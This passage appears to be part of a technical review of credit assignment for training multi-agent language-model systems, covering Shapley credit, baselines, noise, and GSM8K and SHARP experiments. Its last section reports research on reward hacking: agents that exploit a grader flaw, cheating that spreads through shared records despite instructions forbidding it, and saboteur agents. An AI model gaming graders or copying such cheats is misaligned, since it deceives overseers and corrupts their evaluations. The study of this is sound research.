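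### Swaps, fresh verdicts and other conventions

For real agents, the developer can write down the change that the credit predicts, swap or remove an agent, and compare the prediction with the result, much as with predictions for unseen teams. With 25 marks per team, the error is about 4 points, so the checker's predicted 20-point effect would be clear, but a 5-point improvement from a new checker would not.

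Credit has to be checked against new verdicts because, as Chen and colleagues point out, comparing a method's credits with its own estimates shows only that the method is self-consistent. They therefore tested their method against fresh reruns. They also measured repeatability by splitting the reruns for each decision into halves and comparing the two rankings of alternative messages. For the first decision, the rankings correlated at 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Most of the drop occurred because the first agent in the longer chain had little influence on the result, so its alternative messages differed very little in their effects. Unrepeatable credit can therefore mean that an agent's choices hardly affect the result.

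When exact checks are expensive, a developer can run them on a random sample and correct the estimates. Ben-Gal and Tong use

corrected credit = estimate + (Z/p) · (exact result − estimate),

where p is the chance of checking a case and Z is 1 if the check takes place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimate is 15, an exact check would give 25, and p is 1/4. The corrected credit is 55 a quarter of the time and 15 otherwise, which averages 25. They prove that the best plan checks a case more often when its estimate is likely to be wrong or has a large effect on training, and less often when the check is expensive. On logged answers to mathematics problems, they spent a fifth of the checking budget on a random pilot to learn where errors were likely. With enough budget to check a quarter of the cases, this left 24% as much error, weighted by its effect on training, as checking at random.

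Recalculating the credit under other conventions is cheaper, because it needs no new verdicts:

| Calculation | Planner | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares of the scores | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Shapley shares of the square roots of the scores | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| Shapley shares of the squared scores | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Leave-one-out contributions, scaled to 100% | 29% | 57% | 14% |

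The agents rank in the same order in every row, so a developer can safely call the writer the largest contributor. The checker's share varies threefold, however, so a figure of 9% means little without the scale and definition used to calculate it.

### Why training does not need accurate shares

An agent's update is its training signal multiplied by Ψ, the direction that makes its actual output more likely. In symbols, Ψ(a) is the gradient of log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of output a. Averaged over everything the agent might write, Ψ is zero:

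Σ π(a) Ψ(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline b from the signal changes the average update by b times this sum, which is zero, as long as b doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

Suppose the planner writes good and weak plans equally often, and one parameter raises the probability of a good plan. Ψ is then +0.5 for a good plan and −0.5 for a weak one. The average scores are 96 and 84, as before.

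| Training signal | Update after a good plan | Update after a weak plan | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's score | +48 | −42 | +3 |
| Score minus 50 (no planner) | +23 | −17 | +3 |
| Score minus 90 (the usual score) | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The planner learns the same thing on average from all three signals, and subtracting an arbitrary 20 would not change that. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a critic used as a baseline can be badly wrong without biasing the training, but all of its error ends up in the credit.

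The baseline must not depend on the output of the agent being credited. Li and colleagues meet this condition by having their solving agent answer again without the thinking agent's message. A violation is easy to miss when training compares several attempts at the same problem, because the baseline then must not depend on any of the agent's attempts. In 40 small simulated systems, Ben-Gal and Tong tried a baseline that left out only the current attempt, and the median bias was 17% of the size of the correct update.

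### Three sources of noise

Since valid signals agree on average, individual credit can help only by making updates less noisy. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise of a signal X into three parts:

noise(X) = Var[Ψ(ḡ − B\*)] + E[ω̄(β − B\*)²] + E[ωζ²].

Here ḡ is the expected score given what all the agents wrote, β is the baseline, and B\* is the best possible baseline. ζ is the remaining randomness in the signal, ω is the squared length of Ψ, and ω̄ is the average of ω in the given situation. No choice of baseline can lower the first part. The second part grows with the distance between β and B\*. The third part comes from chance in the router, the later agents and the verdict, and from errors in estimating the credit.

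For the planner, the best baseline is 90 and ω is always 0.25. The floor is zero because good and weak plans both give an update of +3. With the team's score as the signal, the baseline is 0 and the second part is 0.25 × 90² = 2,025. A baseline of 50 cuts it to 0.25 × 40² = 400, and a baseline of 90 removes it. If verdicts have a standard deviation of 15, the third part is 0.25 × 15² = 56 for all three baselines. But if the 50 comes from a single extra verdict, the third part doubles. Individual credit reduces noise only if the better baseline removes more noise than the estimate adds.

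A less noisy signal also allows a higher learning rate, which makes each update to the agent larger. When the signal is noisy, larger updates can undo what the agent has already learned.

### The GSM8K experiments

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They used three agents built from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, each with its own instructions and trainable weights. Before training, the agents solved between 51% and 61% of the problems. All three answered each problem, a router picked one answer, and training used only that answer's grade. A program could grade the other two answers afterwards, which gave the exact removal contributions for comparison.

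The table gives the mean squared size of the updates relative to those under the shared reward, where every agent gets the team's score. Values below 1 mean less noise.

| Training signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Paying only the picked agent | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal contribution, learned predictor | 1.90 | 15.4 |
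| Estimated removal contribution, agreement predictor | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Hybrid, agreement predictor | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The learned predictor is a small network trained on past grades. The agreement predictor rates an answer by how many other answers to the problem end in the same number. The hybrid uses a prediction in place of the noisy division by the router's probabilities.

The hybrid's advantage disappeared with the learned predictor and reversed under GRPO, a common training method that rescales the rewards for each problem to a fixed spread. Under GRPO, the hybrid's updates were 1.92 times as noisy as those under the shared reward.

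With three agents, a less noisy reward did not improve training. Over seven repetitions of 500 updates, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the estimated contribution and 3.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid led the estimated contribution by 2.9 points after five repetitions (p = 0.007), but the lead disappeared after two more. In one of those two, the accuracy of an agent trained on the hybrid fell from 54% to 22%. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, so reducing the noise could help only a little.

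Larger teams have more to gain from individual credit, because each agent's shared reward depends on the luck of all the others. For one of the two roles trained, with a router that picks at random, the noise of the estimated removal contribution relative to the shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

The next test therefore used teams of nine. Three agents stayed untrained, and the other six filled two roles, with three identical copies in each. The copies in a role saw the same problems and the same picked answers, but each learned from a different signal. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, followed in brackets by the number of copies that lost more than 5 points.

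| Learning rate | Shared reward | Paying only the picked agent | Estimated removal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

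In the planned test, which used the three lowest learning rates, the copy trained on its contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was also twice that of the shared-reward copy. With each signal at its best rate, training on contributions gained 5.5 points more than training on the shared reward, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points.

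Rewarding agents by their contributions did not clearly beat rewarding only the picked agent. It did better in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071), but worse on average at the middle rate of the planned test. The random router favoured the simpler rule by removing its bias, so this test doesn't show how much that bias would hurt performance with a router that reads the answers.

Ben-Gal and Tong wrote down their predictions before collecting the data and reported the failures:

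- In an early study, three of five predictions failed. The bias from paying only the picked agent was too small to detect, that signal was quieter than the shared reward instead of noisier, and signals with less relative noise did not train faster.
- In the main noise study, two of eleven failed. The bias again went undetected, and one agent's Ψ did not average to zero as it should. They corrected the measurement after seeing this, which changed the noise ratios by at most 1.8%.
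- All four predictions about training three agents failed.
- With nine agents, the prediction that contributions would beat paying only the picked agent failed.

The evidence for the bias is a proof and simulations of eight small systems. In all eight, rewarding only the picked agent ended with worse results than using the shared reward. Nobody has yet measured the bias in these language models.

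### SHARP and its ablations

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026), trains a planner that hands subtasks to workers with tools such as web search. One language model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × (team's success) + 0.9 × (agent's credit) + 0.1 × (share of valid tool calls).

A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's output masked. Answers are either right or wrong, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is a constant times the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. If three workers earn 1, 0 and −1, that average is 1/3. The method's name refers to Shapley, but neither credit is a Shapley value. The planner's credit can't be negative, however bad the plan, and it is zero if the workers duplicate one another so closely that masking any one of them doesn't change the result.

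The paper reports relative gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. Each gain is measured against the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, 1.75 points above the best competitor, MATPO, which gives every agent the team's reward. On one of the tests, SHARP's lead was only 0.19 points.

To isolate the credit, the researchers removed parts of it and tested the result on 200 questions:

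| Credit during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Both | 50.76% |

The gain from both amounts to between seven and eight of the 200 questions. With that many questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, although comparing methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Adding credit also roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and the experiment had no control that used the extra time for more ordinary training. The ablation didn't include a different credit rule either, so it is stronger evidence for adding some individual signal than for this particular one.

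The paper also reports that harmful calls to workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. But it counts a call as harmful when its credit is negative, and the agents had trained on that same credit.

### Other trials against a shared reward

The strongest result for individual credit comes from Chen and colleagues, whose replay method beat two alternatives. The stronger alternative gave every decision in a run the same score and used the same number of runs as the replay method, so it serves as a shared-reward control. On the harder mathematics test, accuracy was 82.8% with replay credit and 74.5% with the shared score. On GSM8K, both reached 93.4%.

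The removal credit of Li and colleagues helped less, beating the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the same harder test for four models trained with GRPO. On a small set of competition problems, one model scored 10 points higher with removal credit and another scored 12.5 points lower. A fifth model, trained with a different method, scored 2.6 points lower on the main test. Removal credit also required extra grading, and only the thinking agent received the credit, because removing the solving agent leaves no answer to grade.

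In a test on radiology reports, agents trained on a shared reward did better than agents trained on individual credit. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) trained three agents to describe different regions of a chest X-ray and a fourth to combine their notes into a report. In the credit version, the fourth agent rewrote each report without one agent's notes, and the omitted agent's reward was the drop in score. On a measure of correct findings, the shared-reward version scored 0.556 and the credit version 0.518, slightly below the 0.523 of a single untrained model.

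Baba and colleagues suggest that the score drop partly reflects how well the fourth agent handles missing notes, which never happens in use. That makes the credit a poor measure of contribution, but it doesn't necessarily bias training. If the regional agents work independently, the score without an agent's notes is a valid baseline no matter how bad the rewritten report is. Noise from the extra report, or the training method's rescaling of rewards, seems more likely to have caused the worse result.

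### Credit for fooling the overseer

All these methods assume the verdict is correct. Suppose the verdict on team S is the true quality of its work plus an error, v(S) = q(S) + e(S). Shapley values are additive, so each agent's credit is the sum of its credit for quality and its credit for error. If the writer adopts a confident tone that adds 12 points to any report without improving it, the writer's credit rises by exactly 12. Swapping in another writer to check this credit would confirm the 12 points, because the same overseer judges the new report.

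Valid training signals don't remove the incentive either. On average, they push the writer in the same direction as the shared reward, so the writer learns the tone in both cases, and may learn it sooner with less noise.

An error in the answer key can also make good work look harmful. In one example from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker looked it up and correctly reported that no formal parties existed. When the method masked that reply, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", which the key evidently accepted, so the method classed the worker as harmful.

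Errors can also spread through a team. In a DeepMind simulation described by Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to pass the other 34.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled experiments on this kind of spread. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 4% when they saw only honest work, and 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed greatly, and Claude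 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

No agent in these experiments received credit or training, so the cheating spread only through what agents read. Training on the same verdicts would presumably give cheating a second way to spread. The first cheater could also get credit for the later cheats, because a rerun without its example would contain fewer accepted solutions.

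The results also matter for planted agents, because a saboteur can change how its teammates behave. A developer should test the saboteur in a separate copy of the system and keep its work out of any record that other agents will read.

To find out which agents benefit from an overseer's errors, a developer can have experts judge a sample of the same reports more carefully, including some by smaller teams. Subtracting the experts' scores from the overseer's gives an estimate of e(S), and the usual calculation then gives each agent's credit for the error. The writer with the confident tone would get credit for 12 points of the error.

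It is better to do this before the other agents see the verdict. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better in the large networks, where they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.
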